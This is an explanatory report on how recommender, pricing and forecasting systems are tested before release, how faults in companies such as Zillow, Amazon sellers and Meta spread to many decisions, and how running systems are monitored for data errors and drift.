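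Instacart replied that these were random tests that retailers used to learn about customers' preferences, and that the prices didn't depend on personal data. The volunteers' results are consistent with this, since they showed that prices differed but not how the software assigned them. To detect personalisation, investigators would need to check whether the same kinds of people repeatedly got higher prices. Instacart ended the tests later that month.

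Since November 2025, New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has required the businesses it covers to label personalised prices with the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Each violation can cost up to $1,000. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, had challenged the law in court, arguing that the wording would make shoppers suspicious of ordinary discounts, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025.

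The law requires disclosure but doesn't ban the practice. A random price test that uses no personal data needs no label, although shoppers still pay different amounts. The label doesn't show which data the algorithm used or whether other people are paying more or less.

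## How a change is tested before it reaches everyone

Instacart's price tests were experiments on real customers. Companies use similar experiments to decide whether to release a new recommender, ordering policy or pricing system, but they usually start with cheaper checks that customers don't notice. Practice varies, but a cautious release goes through six stages.

| Stage | What happens | What it can miss |
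|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | The new system runs on past data | Responses to items the old system never showed |
| Shadow run | The new system receives live requests, but nobody acts on its output | Any change in behaviour that its output would cause |
| Small release | Perhaps 1% of users get the new system for hours or days | Small effects, slow effects and rare harms |
| A/B test | Two random groups use the old and new systems, often for one or two weeks | Rare harms, long-run effects and effects that spread between groups |
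| Wider release | The company raises the share of users in steps | Slow effects, because few users remain for comparison |
| Holdout group | A small group keeps the old system for months | Which of many changes caused a difference |

### Why offline gains often vanish

To evaluate a recommender offline, engineers typically hide the latest part of each user's history and check how highly the new system ranks the hidden items. This is fast and can't harm anyone, but the history suffers from exposure bias. Suppose the old system showed a user ten repair videos and the user clicked on one. If the new system ranks an eleventh video first, the check counts this as a mistake, even if the user would have preferred that video. Offline scores tend to favour systems that resemble the old one. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that the results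 also depend on how researchers filter the data, choose the candidate items and split the records into training and test sets.

A correct prediction may also be of little use, because a recommender can score well by suggesting what the viewer would have watched anyway, such as the next episode of a series. This may partly explain why Kuaishou's GEMs improved much more offline than in the live test.

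Engineers also tend to pick the best of many attempts. If they evaluate 20 changes that have no effect, noise will make the best one look, on average, about 1.9 standard errors better than the existing system. That apparent gain disappears in the next test.

A company can check which offline measures predict live results. Wilm and Normann (2025) did this at OTTO, a German online retailer, in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*. They served several test groups at once from a single model, each with different offline scores, and found offline measures that matched click rates, purchases after a click and units sold.

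### Estimating a new system's results from the old one's logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new system would have performed, using only the old system's logs. It extends inverse propensity weighting by comparing how likely each system was to show the same item:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

For visit *i*, *x* is the information the system had about the user, *a* is the item it showed, and *r* is the outcome, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Each *π* is the probability that a system shows that item to that user. In an invented example, a site chooses between two videos and has logged 10,000 visits.

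| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the old system shows it | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that the new system shows it | 20% | 80% |
| Clicks in the log | 360 from 9,000 views | 60 from 1,000 views |
| Weight of each click | 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 |
| Weighted clicks | 80 | 480 |

The weighted clicks add up to 560, so the new system's estimated click rate is 5.6%, compared with 4.2% for the old one. But most of the estimate comes from only 60 clicks. The estimate's standard error is 0.62 percentage points, whereas showing the new system to 10,000 visitors would give 0.23. The log would need about seven times as many visits to match that precision.

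The weights become far more extreme for a whole page, because two systems rarely choose the same 35 posts in the same order. Engineers can treat each position separately, but then they must assume that clicks on one item don't depend on its neighbours. Another method, doubly robust estimation, uses a model to predict the outcome for every item and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. It gives the right answer on average if either the predictions or the logged probabilities are correct. It still can't evaluate items that the old system never showed, unless engineers trust the model's predictions for them.

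Off-policy estimates are usually less accurate than A/B tests, but Konishi (2026) argues in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* that they can sometimes identify the better of two systems more reliably. When engineers evaluate both systems on the same log, an unusual batch of users raises or lowers both estimates together, so much of the noise cancels out when they are compared. If each estimate from an A/B test has a standard error of 0.3 points, the difference has an error of 0.42, because the two groups of users are separate. Two off-policy estimates with errors of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.9 give a difference with an error of only 0.27. The comparison can still be biased in favour of one system.

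### Cheaper comparisons of large models

For a large recommender, even offline evaluation takes a lot of computing, because engineers have to retrain the full model to test each change. Netflix tries changes on smaller models first, and Xu and colleagues say only those that pass go into billion-parameter training runs. However, a small-scale test can be misleading. In *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) added film genres to the input of a recommender built on Meta's Llama language model. This made the recommender worse when they trained it on a little data but better when they used the full data set.

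Their solution is to train at five sizes, from 10% to 50% of full scale, and extend the trend. They assume that the prediction error follows

$$\text{loss} = a N^b D^c$$

where *N* is the size of the model, *D* is the amount of training data, and *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers estimated from the small runs. If both size and data shrink together, a run at half scale costs about a quarter as much as a full run. The five runs therefore cost 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.55 of a full one. Engineers approve the change if the fitted curve gives at least a 90% chance that it lowers the full-scale loss by more than 1%.

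Chen and colleagues tried more than 40 changes on three types of recommender and report that the method separated helpful changes from useless or harmful ones. But they note that a 0.1% cut in loss can matter commercially, so a 1% threshold would reject many changes a company might want. The curve also failed to fit one very small language model. Chen and colleagues call their comparisons "A/B experiments", but these compare models on past data and involve no live users, so a change that passes still needs a real A/B test.

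### Shadow runs and small releases

Netflix's one-week test of its larger model on live traffic was a shadow run. Other parts of the service received the new model's output through the same connections as in normal use. A shadow run can reveal missing inputs, slow responses and software faults that don't appear on a prepared data set. With an ordering system, staff can also spot a proposed order for 10,000 blouses before any supplier receives it. But customers still respond only to the old system, so if the new policy would have stocked more blouses, the shadow run can't show whether they would have sold.

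A small release tests a change on real users while limiting how many a fault can affect. It works well for catching large failures, such as a page that no longer loads on older phones. With 10,000 users in each group, however, engineers could reliably detect a change in a 5% purchase rate only if the relative change were about 17% or more. Most changes to a mature system have much smaller effects.

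### How many users an A/B test needs

A standard rule, given in *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023), is that each group needs about

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

users, where *σ²* is the variance of the outcome and *δ* is the smallest effect that the company wants to detect. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. These choices correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 standard errors, and 2 × (0.84 + 1.96)² is 15.7, which the rule rounds up to 16.

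For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose 5% of users buy something and the company wants to detect a 1% relative change, from 5% to 5.05%. Each group then needs

$$n = \frac{16 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.0005^2} \approx 3 \text{ million}$$

Now suppose that 1 user in 10,000 suffers some harm, such as a fraud that began with a recommended advertisement, and the company wants to detect a 10% rise. The effect is only 1 extra case per 100,000 users, so each group needs

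$$n = \frac{16 \times 0.0001 \times 0.9999}{0.00001^2} \approx 16 \text{ million}$$

The harm test needs five times as many users, even to detect a relative change ten times as large. Detecting a 1% rise in the harm would take 1.6 billion users per group.

Routine A/B tests therefore detect changes in revenue far more easily than changes in rare harms. A test with 3 million users per group has an 80% chance of detecting the 1% change in purchases, but only about a 22% chance of detecting the 10% rise in harm. If a company then released the change to 400 million users, about 4,000 more people would be harmed.

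Companies can test a change on fewer users if they use a more sensitive measure. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (Jeunen, 2024) describes a method from the social media company ShareChat that combines short-term signals into a measure designed to predict a slow result such as user retention. In the best case, the method needed 12% of the original sample. It makes the company's main goal easier to measure, but it doesn't help detect harms that those signals don't reflect.

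Rare harms are also hard to count. Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules by having a language model label a daily sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains why false alarms matter so much. If 0.1% of views break a rule and the model also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, about half of the recorded violations are false. A real 10% rise in violations would then look like a 5% rise, and a simple random sample would need to be about twice as large to detect it as it would without false alarms.

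### Guardrails that can block a release

A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get much worse, even if the change achieves its main aim. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's system. In its example, a change is meant to increase the time people spend listening to music, and podcast listening is the guardrail. Spotify also checks whether any measure has clearly deteriorated, including the share of users whose app crashes, and whether the experiment ran correctly. If a test should split a million users equally but records 503,000 in one group and 497,000 in the other, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The new version may be crashing before it can record some users.

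A guardrail offers little protection if it only requires "no significant decline". In the harm example, a test with 3 million users per group could show no difference and still have a 95% confidence interval from a 16% fall to a 16% rise. A non-inferiority test is stricter because it requires evidence that any harm is smaller than a stated margin. With a 10% margin and the usual one-sided 5% error rate, the test would need about 12 million users per group, even if the change were harmless.

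A test with several guardrails needs even more users. If each of five independent guardrails has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, the chance that all five pass is only 33%. Raising each guardrail's chance to 96% would bring the overall chance back to about 80%, but would require nearly twice as many users. Companies don't also need a stricter significance level, because a release has to pass every guardrail, so adding one can only make approval harder. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) reports that this unnecessary correction is widespread.

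At Meta, Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, found that practitioners often give up on non-inferiority tests because they need so many users. They propose calculating the expected loss instead, which multiplies the chance of harm by its average size if it occurs. With an estimated effect *m* and a standard error *s*, this is

$$s\,\phi(m/s) - m\,\Phi(-m/s)$$

where *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve and *Φ* is the area to its left. They block a release if the expected loss is above 1% and ask people to review it if the loss is at least 0.3%. The three changes below are invented.

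| Estimated effect | Standard error | "No significant decline" rule | Expected loss | Result with Meta's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | Pass | 0.2% | Release |
| 0% | 4% | Pass | 1.6% | Block |
| −0.2% | 0.05% | Fail | 0.2% | Release |

The usual rule rewards a team for running a test too small to detect a problem, whereas expected loss penalises such a test. In Meta's trial on 17 past experiments, the thresholds matched all of an expert committee's decisions. When the researchers held out one experiment at a time, the thresholds matched all 14 releases and two of the three rejections. The trial was small, and the committee may have been wrong. Small permitted losses can also add up. If 100 releases each lowered a measure by 0.2%, it would fall by 18% in total.

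### When one group affects the other

An A/B test can mislead when the new system also affects people who don't use it. Suppose a shop has 100 coats. Half of its visitors get the old recommender and would buy 60 coats if there were enough stock. The other half get a new one and would buy 80. If the coats go to the two groups in proportion to demand, the new group buys 57 and the old group 43. The test shows a 33% gain, but the new recommender has only moved sales from one group to the other, because the shop would sell all 100 coats with either system.

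This problem is called interference. It also occurs when a new system uses up an advertiser's budget sooner, leaving less for the control group. Interference between friends can hide an effect. If a new feed encourages people to post more, their friends in the control group see the extra posts too, and the groups look more alike. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the long tests of chronological feeds at several platforms measured only the people viewing those feeds. The tests therefore don't show how the feeds affected viewers' friends or people who post. The two groups can also influence each other if the old and new models train on combined data from both groups.

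Companies can reduce interference by randomising larger units:

- **Markets.** Everyone in one city gets the old system and everyone in another gets the new one. This works if the cities don't share stock or sellers, but there may be only a few cities, and they differ in many ways.
- **Clusters.** The company keeps closely connected users or similar products together, as Zalando did with articles in its 23 pricing tests. Links between clusters can still cause some interference.
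- **Time periods.** A whole market switches between the systems, perhaps every few hours. If the new system sells out of coats in the morning, however, it also affects the old system's results in the afternoon, and no group uses one system long enough to show long-run effects.

All three methods need more data, because people in the same unit tend to behave alike. If each cluster has *m* users with a correlation of *ρ* between their outcomes, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 1,000 users per cluster and a correlation of only 0.01, that factor is about 11, so the purchase test would need 33 million users per group instead of 3 million.

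### Effects that take months to appear

Large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, most of them far too short to measure the results the platforms care about. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. They reported that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size along a simple exponential curve, a two-week test shows only a little over a quarter of it.

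Facebook tested whether sending fewer notifications would reduce use of the app. *Notifications* (Analytics at Meta, 2023) reports that people who received fewer notifications used Facebook less at first, but after a year they were using it more than the control group. A team that judged the change after two weeks would probably have rejected it.

Google found a similar delay with search ads. People who see poor ads gradually learn to ignore them, so showing more ads can raise revenue in a short test while making later ads less effective. To separate this learning from the immediate effect, a company can show both groups the same ads after several months and check whether they still respond differently. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes how long experiments were used to build a model that predicts the long-run effect from short-run measures. Google then halved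 the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

Most experts at the workshop thought such reversals were rare. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months. Two months may still be too short, though. Companies also usually stop tests with very bad early results, so there is less evidence about how harmful effects develop. The experts expected reversals mainly with changes to content quality, aggressive ways of making money in games, and some pricing tests. Short tests are therefore least reliable for some of the changes most likely to affect users' welfare.

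Predicting long-run results from short-run ones can also create a new proxy target. One participant gave the example of a company that finds people who are active on day 7 are often still active on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification on day 7, activity that day will rise but will no longer predict day 60 activity well.

Holdout groups let a company keep measuring a change's effects after a wide release. Without one, it may have to simulate the old system, as Alibaba did. Facebook has kept some users out of all the changes it tests, and Collis used that group as a nine-year experiment on advertising in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*.

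Holdouts require engineers to keep old software working, and some users miss real improvements. Many holdouts also withhold dozens of changes at once, so if the holdout group ends up more satisfied than everyone else, the company knows that something went wrong but not which change to reverse. Like other tests, a small holdout also has difficulty detecting rare harms. A holdout of 1 million people would contain only about 100 cases of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, and chance alone would often move that number by 10 or more.

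## How one fault reaches millions of decisions

A system can pass every test and still fail months later because its data, settings or surrounding software have changed. The fault then affects every decision that depends on the faulty part. Faults can enter at four points.

| Entry point | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The system receives a wrong or misleading value | False shipping charges in a price feed |
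| Model | The inputs are right but the prediction is wrong | Zillow's house-price forecasts |
| Decision rule | The rule turns reasonable inputs into a bad action | Goods repriced to a penny on Amazon |
| Surrounding software | A filter, cap or connection stops working | Facebook posts that escaped demotion |

### Input data: false shipping charges

In an undated forum thread, *Possible Pricing Error*, Amazon sellers described an input fault that affected their repricing software, which automatically changes a shop's prices to keep up with competitors. They said that one afternoon Amazon's data feed began to include extra shipping charges, and that the software subtracted these charges from the price of the goods.

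One seller's £6 items sold for 67p, the price the software would set if it aimed for a total of £6 and the feed contained a false shipping charge of £5.33. The seller made over 300 sales and expected to lose £2 to £3 on each. Another seller had tried for hours to fix the problem, without success. The repricing rule would have passed any test that used correct data. The sellers, not Amazon, diagnosed the fault.

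Data can also be accurate but unsuitable for the decision. In AdExchanger's *Meta’s Ad Platform Is Going Haywire In Time For The Holidays (Again)* (2025), two advertisers reported that Meta had switched on an AI feature for promotional offers without being asked. The feature sometimes found old sale prices in an account and advertised them as current. David Herrmann, who runs an advertising agency, said it had offered a 100% discount because the account contained codes for sending free gifts. The codes were genuine, but the advertiser had never meant them for the public. Meta said it had fixed a few technical bugs.

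### Model: Zillow's house-price forecasts

Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes in April 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. It used software to estimate what each home would sell for, then bought the home, renovated it and put it up for sale. In October 2021 it paused purchases and blamed a labour shortage, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that it soon became clear Zillow had been overpaying. On 2 November the company announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its staff.

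The first three figures below come from the results that Zillow Group (2021) published that day. The Real Deal (2022) reported the fourth.

| Figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Write-down, third quarter | $304 million | Homes bought for more than Zillow now expected to get for them |
| Further losses expected, fourth quarter | $240–265 million | Mainly homes Zillow had still to buy |
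| Loss before tax, third quarter | $422 million | The whole home-buying division |
| Loss for 2021 | About $880 million | The home-buying business |

Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The write-down comes to about $31,000 per home bought, or 8% of the average resale price of roughly $387,000. Independent errors of 8% in either direction would have averaged out to under 0.1% over that many homes, so Zillow's estimates must have been too high on many homes at once. Zillow bought one home for $350,000, relisted it almost immediately for $366,000 and sold it three months later for $329,000, according to Fortune (2022).

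Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed forecast error, saying home prices had proved far harder to predict than the company expected. In ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company adds that its home-buying service would have been consistently profitable only at a large scale, which required too much capital. Input reports that prices rose by an average of 17.5% from late 2020 to late 2021, so the forecasts must have been too high even for a rising market.

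The write-down was also a forecast, and it seems to have been too pessimistic. Zillow later sold its remaining homes faster and at smaller losses than it had expected. Input reports a fourth-quarter loss of $93 million, compared with the expected $240–265 million. The division's full loss for the quarter must have been higher, at about $340 million, since it had already lost $539 million by September.

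**Adverse selection** is another possible explanation, which Darden's business-school teaching case *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* raises. Owners know things about their homes that aren't in the model's data, such as a damp cellar or a noisy neighbour. Suppose that, among homes with identical data, half are worth $380,000 and half are worth $420,000. Zillow offers the model's estimate of $400,000, which is the correct average. If owners know the true value, only those with $380,000 homes accept, so Zillow overpays by $20,000 on every purchase even though the forecast is right on average.

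This problem presumably existed from the start, so it doesn't by itself explain why the division's loss jumped from $118 million in the first half of 2021 to $422 million in the third quarter, on lower revenue. But it could have made a forecasting error more expensive. When price growth slows and a model's forecasts don't yet reflect it, its offers become unusually generous, and more owners accept them.

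A third possibility is that **managers raised the bids** to make the business grow faster. Adding 5% to every offer would lead a company to overpay even if its forecasts were perfect. Zillow had a motive because it needed scale, and it bought more than three homes for every one it sold that quarter. But forecasts that are too high also attract more sellers, so this ratio fits either explanation. Zillow's announcement doesn't describe any decision to raise bids, though a company has some incentive to blame the market rather than its managers.

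Forecast error is the best supported of the three explanations, and adverse selection probably contributed. Zillow could use its own records to tell them apart. Forecasts that were too high only for the homes it bought would suggest adverse selection, but if they were also too high for homes whose owners refused its offers, that would suggest a fault in the model. Comparing the forecasts with the offers would show what managers had added.

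### Decision rule: goods for a penny

Between 7 and 8 p.m. on 12 December 2014, thousands of pounds' worth of goods went on sale for a penny each on Amazon's UK site. The sellers all used RepricerExpress, a repricing tool from a company in Derry. Fortune (2014) attributes the prices to a self-reinforcing loop in the software that pushed prices down, the reverse of the loop that pushed the price of a book about flies up to $23.7 million. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) says only that the software offered the goods at minimum prices.

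If two sellers took turns undercutting each other by a penny, a £10 item would need 999 price changes to reach 1p. To reach 1p within an hour, such a loop must have run very quickly or cut prices in much larger steps. If the software instead sent the minimum price directly, the fault lay in the surrounding program rather than the pricing rule. In both cases, a working hard limit at each seller's lowest acceptable price would have blocked the sales.

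The company had a fix in place by 8 p.m., according to ChannelX (2014), which could not establish how many sellers were affected. RepricerExpress's chief executive told Bold (2014) that restoring the old prices took a few more hours. Amazon told Business Insider that it had cancelled the vast majority of the orders, at no cost to sellers.

One video-game retailer had already shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods, and Fortune reports losses of up to $30,000. EcommerceBytes quotes advice that sellers who ship their own orders have time to check the prices first. Sellers who leave shipping to Amazon don't have that time, so automated delivery made the pricing fault more expensive.

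### Surrounding software: posts Facebook failed to demote

Facebook lowers the ranking of some posts that it doesn't delete, including posts from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022) reported on an internal document showing that these demotions had failed.

A bug in Facebook's software had been present since 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021, when engineers saw a surge of misinformation in the feed. Views of posts from accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation rose by as much as 30%. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then came back several times until they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022. Facebook had also failed to demote Russian state media and posts that probably contained nudity or violence.

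Losing a demotion does more damage than a random change to the ranking, because posts that nearly break the rules attract extra engagement, as Zuckerberg noted in 2018. In a hypothetical example, an ordinary post scores 0.30 and a sensational false one scores 0.40. A demotion that halves the false post's score to 0.20 puts it below the ordinary post. Without the demotion, the false post ranks first, even though the ranking model predicted engagement correctly.

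According to the document, the fault had exposed up to half of all feed views to possible "integrity risks". Meta confirmed failures on five occasions but said they had caused only small, temporary increases in its internal measures. TechHQ reports that Meta also told journalists The Verge had "vastly overstated" the problem. Both accounts could be accurate, since a broken step can apply to half of all views but change only a few of them. Meta attributed the failures to a software bug but didn't publicly describe it in detail.

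### Instagram's violent videos

Sometimes outsiders can't tell where a fault entered a system. In late February 2025, Instagram users around the world began seeing videos of people being beaten or killed in Reels, the app's short-video feed. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025), even people who had chosen the strictest setting for sensitive content saw them, and some of the videos had millions of views.

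Meta apologised on 27 February and said it had fixed an error. BOOM's *Meta Fixes Error That Pushed Graphic Videos Into Instagram Feeds* reports that the company disclosed neither the cause nor the number of users affected. Many of the videos carried a "sensitive content" label, according to CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content*, so the software had detected at least some of them. A failure to filter the videos is therefore more likely than a failure to detect violence, but it doesn't explain why the recommender picked so many of them.

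The fix ended the surge, but a later CBS News investigation found that violent videos were still easy to find on Instagram. It also found that some accounts earned money by placing advertisements for gambling sites and other banned advertisers in these videos.

### Advertising budgets spent in a few hours

Meta's advertising software sets the bid for each chance to show an ad. Advertisers can control it with a daily budget and a cost cap, which limits what they pay per sale. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on Sunday 23 April 2023, the software began to spend many advertisers' money far too quickly. Meta's sales staff told four advertisers that a tool for sending people from websites to apps was partly responsible, according to AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch*. Cost caps had also stopped working.

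The daily budgets gave little protection because many advertisers set them at 10 to 20 times their normal spending, so that a successful day wouldn't end early. They relied on the cost cap, rather than the budget, to keep spending down. One clothing seller typically spent $50 to $150 on a Sunday and had a budget of $10,000. Meta's rules allowed spending of up to 125% of the budget, and AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error* reports that she was charged the maximum, $12,500.

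The fault also drove up prices, because the same software was bidding too much for thousands of advertisers at once. MediaPost reported that 36% of 3,000 advertisers tracked by the analytics firm Varos paid at least twice the normal price to show their ads. AdExchanger estimates the total overspend at tens of millions of dollars or more, but Meta published no total.

Meta temporarily stopped showing ads on its network of outside apps and sites and fixed the fault within a day. It later blamed "a technical issue in our automated systems". Refunds began on 12 May, but Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch* reports that they were inconsistent and slower for smaller advertisers.

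Similar problems returned on 14 February 2024. In The Verge's *Meta’s ‘set it and forget it’ AI ad tools are misfiring* (2024), the co-founder of a marketing agency said Meta spent about 75% of two clients' daily budgets within a couple of hours. The price of showing an ad a thousand times rose from under $28 to about $250. He said the software ignored his cost caps several more times, and his agency went back to buying ads manually, which took an extra 10 to 20 minutes. Meta said in April that it had fixed "a few technical issues" but didn't explain them.

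In late 2025, advertisers again told AdExchanger that Meta was spending entire budgets in the first hour of the day, often between 1 and 2 a.m. By then Meta allowed itself to spend 150% to 200% of a daily budget. The three episodes may have had different causes, but fixing each one did not prevent the same kind of loss from recurring.

### Early 2020: when the past stopped being a guide

Each fault described so far began in a single company's system. But in early 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted demand forecasts at retailers that shared no software. Shoppers stocked up on toilet paper and pasta, and bought far fewer clothes for the office. Nothing comparable appeared in the sales records of the previous few years, so models trained on those records failed at the same time, whatever their design.

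If exponential smoothing gives the newest week a weight of 0.3 and demand doubles from 100 to 200 units, the next three forecasts are 130, 151 and 166. The rush may be over by then, and if demand returns to 100, the forecast of 166 is 66% too high. A random forest predicts averages of past cases, so it can't forecast more than the highest sales in its training data. A neural network can forecast more than that, but it has no examples of lockdowns to learn from.

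Spare stock was little help either, because in a shock like this one, most products in a category can outsell their 90% forecasts in the same week. Normally, the few products that do so are scattered across the shop. Retailers also compete for the same suppliers, who can't increase deliveries to everyone.

Engineers could not fix this by reversing a software release, and the unusual data caused further trouble later. The records understated peak demand because shelves were empty. A seasonal model could also predict another rush the following March unless staff marked the first as exceptional. Housing forecasters had similar difficulties. In Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*, Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing-data company Zonda, said in November 2021 that "COVID broke our models".

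### Algorithmic monoculture

Companies that use the same model can also fail together. Researchers call this shared dependence algorithmic monoculture, after the farming of a single crop, which one disease can destroy. In a small example, a fault at one supplier, RepricerExpress, hit many independent shops within an hour.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. Firms that adopt the same algorithm can make worse decisions as a group, even when the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

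In an invented example, two firms take turns hiring one person each from the same three applicants, and both want the best one. A shared algorithm ranks the applicants correctly 70% of the time and otherwise puts them in random order. A firm using its own judgement ranks them correctly only 50% of the time and otherwise puts them in random order, and the two firms' errors are independent.

| | First firm hires the best applicant | Second firm does | Either firm does |
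|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own judgement | 66.7% | 25% | 91.7% |
| Both use the shared algorithm | 80% | 10% | 90% |

The algorithm helps the first firm. But if it ranks the best applicant too low and the first firm overlooks that person, the second firm often does too, because it uses the same ranking. If the firms judged applicants separately, the second would have another chance to notice the mistake.

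Neither firm has a reason to stop using the algorithm on its own. If each is equally likely to choose first, a firm has a 45% chance of hiring the best applicant when both use the algorithm. That chance would fall to about 41% if only that firm went back to its own judgement, and rise to almost 46% if both firms did.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the assumptions. With an algorithm that was right 80% of the time, the two firms would find the best applicant in 93.3% of cases, so sharing it would be an improvement. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical reply to the case against monoculture, accepts that several algorithms provide better information than one if the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the others. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss of welfare in one model of a hiring market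 and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk, but leaves the question open for other models.

These results concern hiring, where only one firm can hire each applicant. Two retailers can both stock the same blouse, so the results don't carry over directly to demand forecasting. A shared forecasting model could still lead many retailers to under-order the same product, which would leave customers unable to buy it elsewhere.

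### Which faults become known

Sudden faults that cost someone money or shock users are more likely to become public. Sellers noticed the penny prices within an hour because orders surged, and advertisers could see that they were losing money. Zillow, as a listed company, had to report its write-down to investors. Facebook's ranking fault caused no obvious loss to any one person, and the public learned of it only after The Verge obtained the internal document.

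Even visible faults often get little attention. Marketing Brew's *‘It can crush our business’* (2024) counted at least a dozen disruptions to advertising tools on Meta's status page between late May and mid-September 2024, four of which Meta classed as major. Meta said there were fewer disruptions than the year before. Meta may appear often in reports of faults partly because it has many advertisers and trade journalists follow it closely, so these reports aren't good evidence that its software is worse than its competitors'.

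Faults that are hard to notice can last much longer. If a forecast is 5% too low for a year, a few more customers find an empty shelf each week and buy elsewhere, and the sales records don't include the lost demand. If a recommender wrongly stops showing a small shop's products, the owner sees sales fall but can't tell whether the cause is a software fault or a change in taste. Known incidents therefore can't show how often automated decisions go wrong, and they probably underrepresent small, long-lasting faults.

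## How running systems are monitored, limited and stopped

Companies check a system for as long as it runs because a fault can appear months after a release. Monitoring software compares measurements with the values engineers expect and raises an alarm when they differ too much. The first checks cover incoming data and the last cover what customers did, so a warning can take from minutes to months.

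| Check | Possible alarm for the blouse | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming data | The price file lists it at $0 | Minutes |
| Training and live inputs | The live system counts fewer page views than the training data for the same day | Hours |
| Drift | 70% of visits come from the shop's app, up from 50% | About a day |
| Calibration | It sells out much more often than the forecast implied | Weeks |
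| Outcomes | More customers return it | Weeks or months |

In 2017, Breck, Cai and colleagues published *The ML Test Score*, a checklist of 28 tests for machine-learning systems, based on experience at Google. They surveyed several dozen teams at the company and found that no test was used by more than 80% of them.

### Checking the data

The first check uses a schema, a written description of what each input should look like. Breck and colleagues give the example of an adult's height, which should be between one and ten feet. A retailer's schema might require that every price is above zero, that fewer than 1% of sales records are missing, and that yesterday's file arrives by 4 a.m. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors in input data can cancel out any gains from better training.

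Rules that check one value at a time miss errors that look normal. A shipping charge of £5.33 is plausible for any one item, so the false charges in Amazon's price feed could have passed such a rule. A sudden rise in the average charge across thousands of items would have been easier to spot. These rules can also miss a change in what a field means. If a price field stops including a 20% sales tax, every value falls by a sixth but remains plausible. Several Google teams assumed that the larger team supplying their data would notice any problem, but that team's checks may not cover what a smaller team needs.

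Strict rules can also exclude accurate data. A rule that rejects any day on which sales more than double may discard real sales from Black Friday. The forecaster then has to work from older data just when demand is changing fastest.

Correct data can still reach the live model in a different form from the training data. A retailer may calculate page views for training from complete records, while the live system uses a fast counter that misses the last hour. The model then underestimates demand. Engineers can find such mismatches by saving a sample of live inputs and recalculating them with the training program, since the two sets of values should be identical. Breck and colleagues call this perhaps their most important test, but it was also one of the least used. One Google team discovered that it had never tested a thousand-line code file that produced its model's inputs.

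### What a drift alarm measures

Drift measures compare today's inputs with those from the training period. A common one is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts an input's values into groups and compares each group's share:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here *q* is a group's share of the training data and *p* is its current share. Suppose half of a shop's visits came from its app and half from its website when engineers trained the model, and the app's share is now 70%. The app contributes 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) ≈ 0.067 and the website contributes −0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.102, so the PSI is about 0.17. That is below the usual alarm threshold of 0.2, but the PSI would exceed the threshold if the app's share rose to 72%.

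The index detects changes in the inputs, whether or not they make the forecasts worse. If app users and website users buy the same things, the forecasts may be as good as before. The forecasts can also get worse while the index stays at zero, because the relationship between the inputs and sales can change even when the inputs don't. For example, the shop may run the same promotions as last year, but they no longer raise sales because a new competitor is cheaper.

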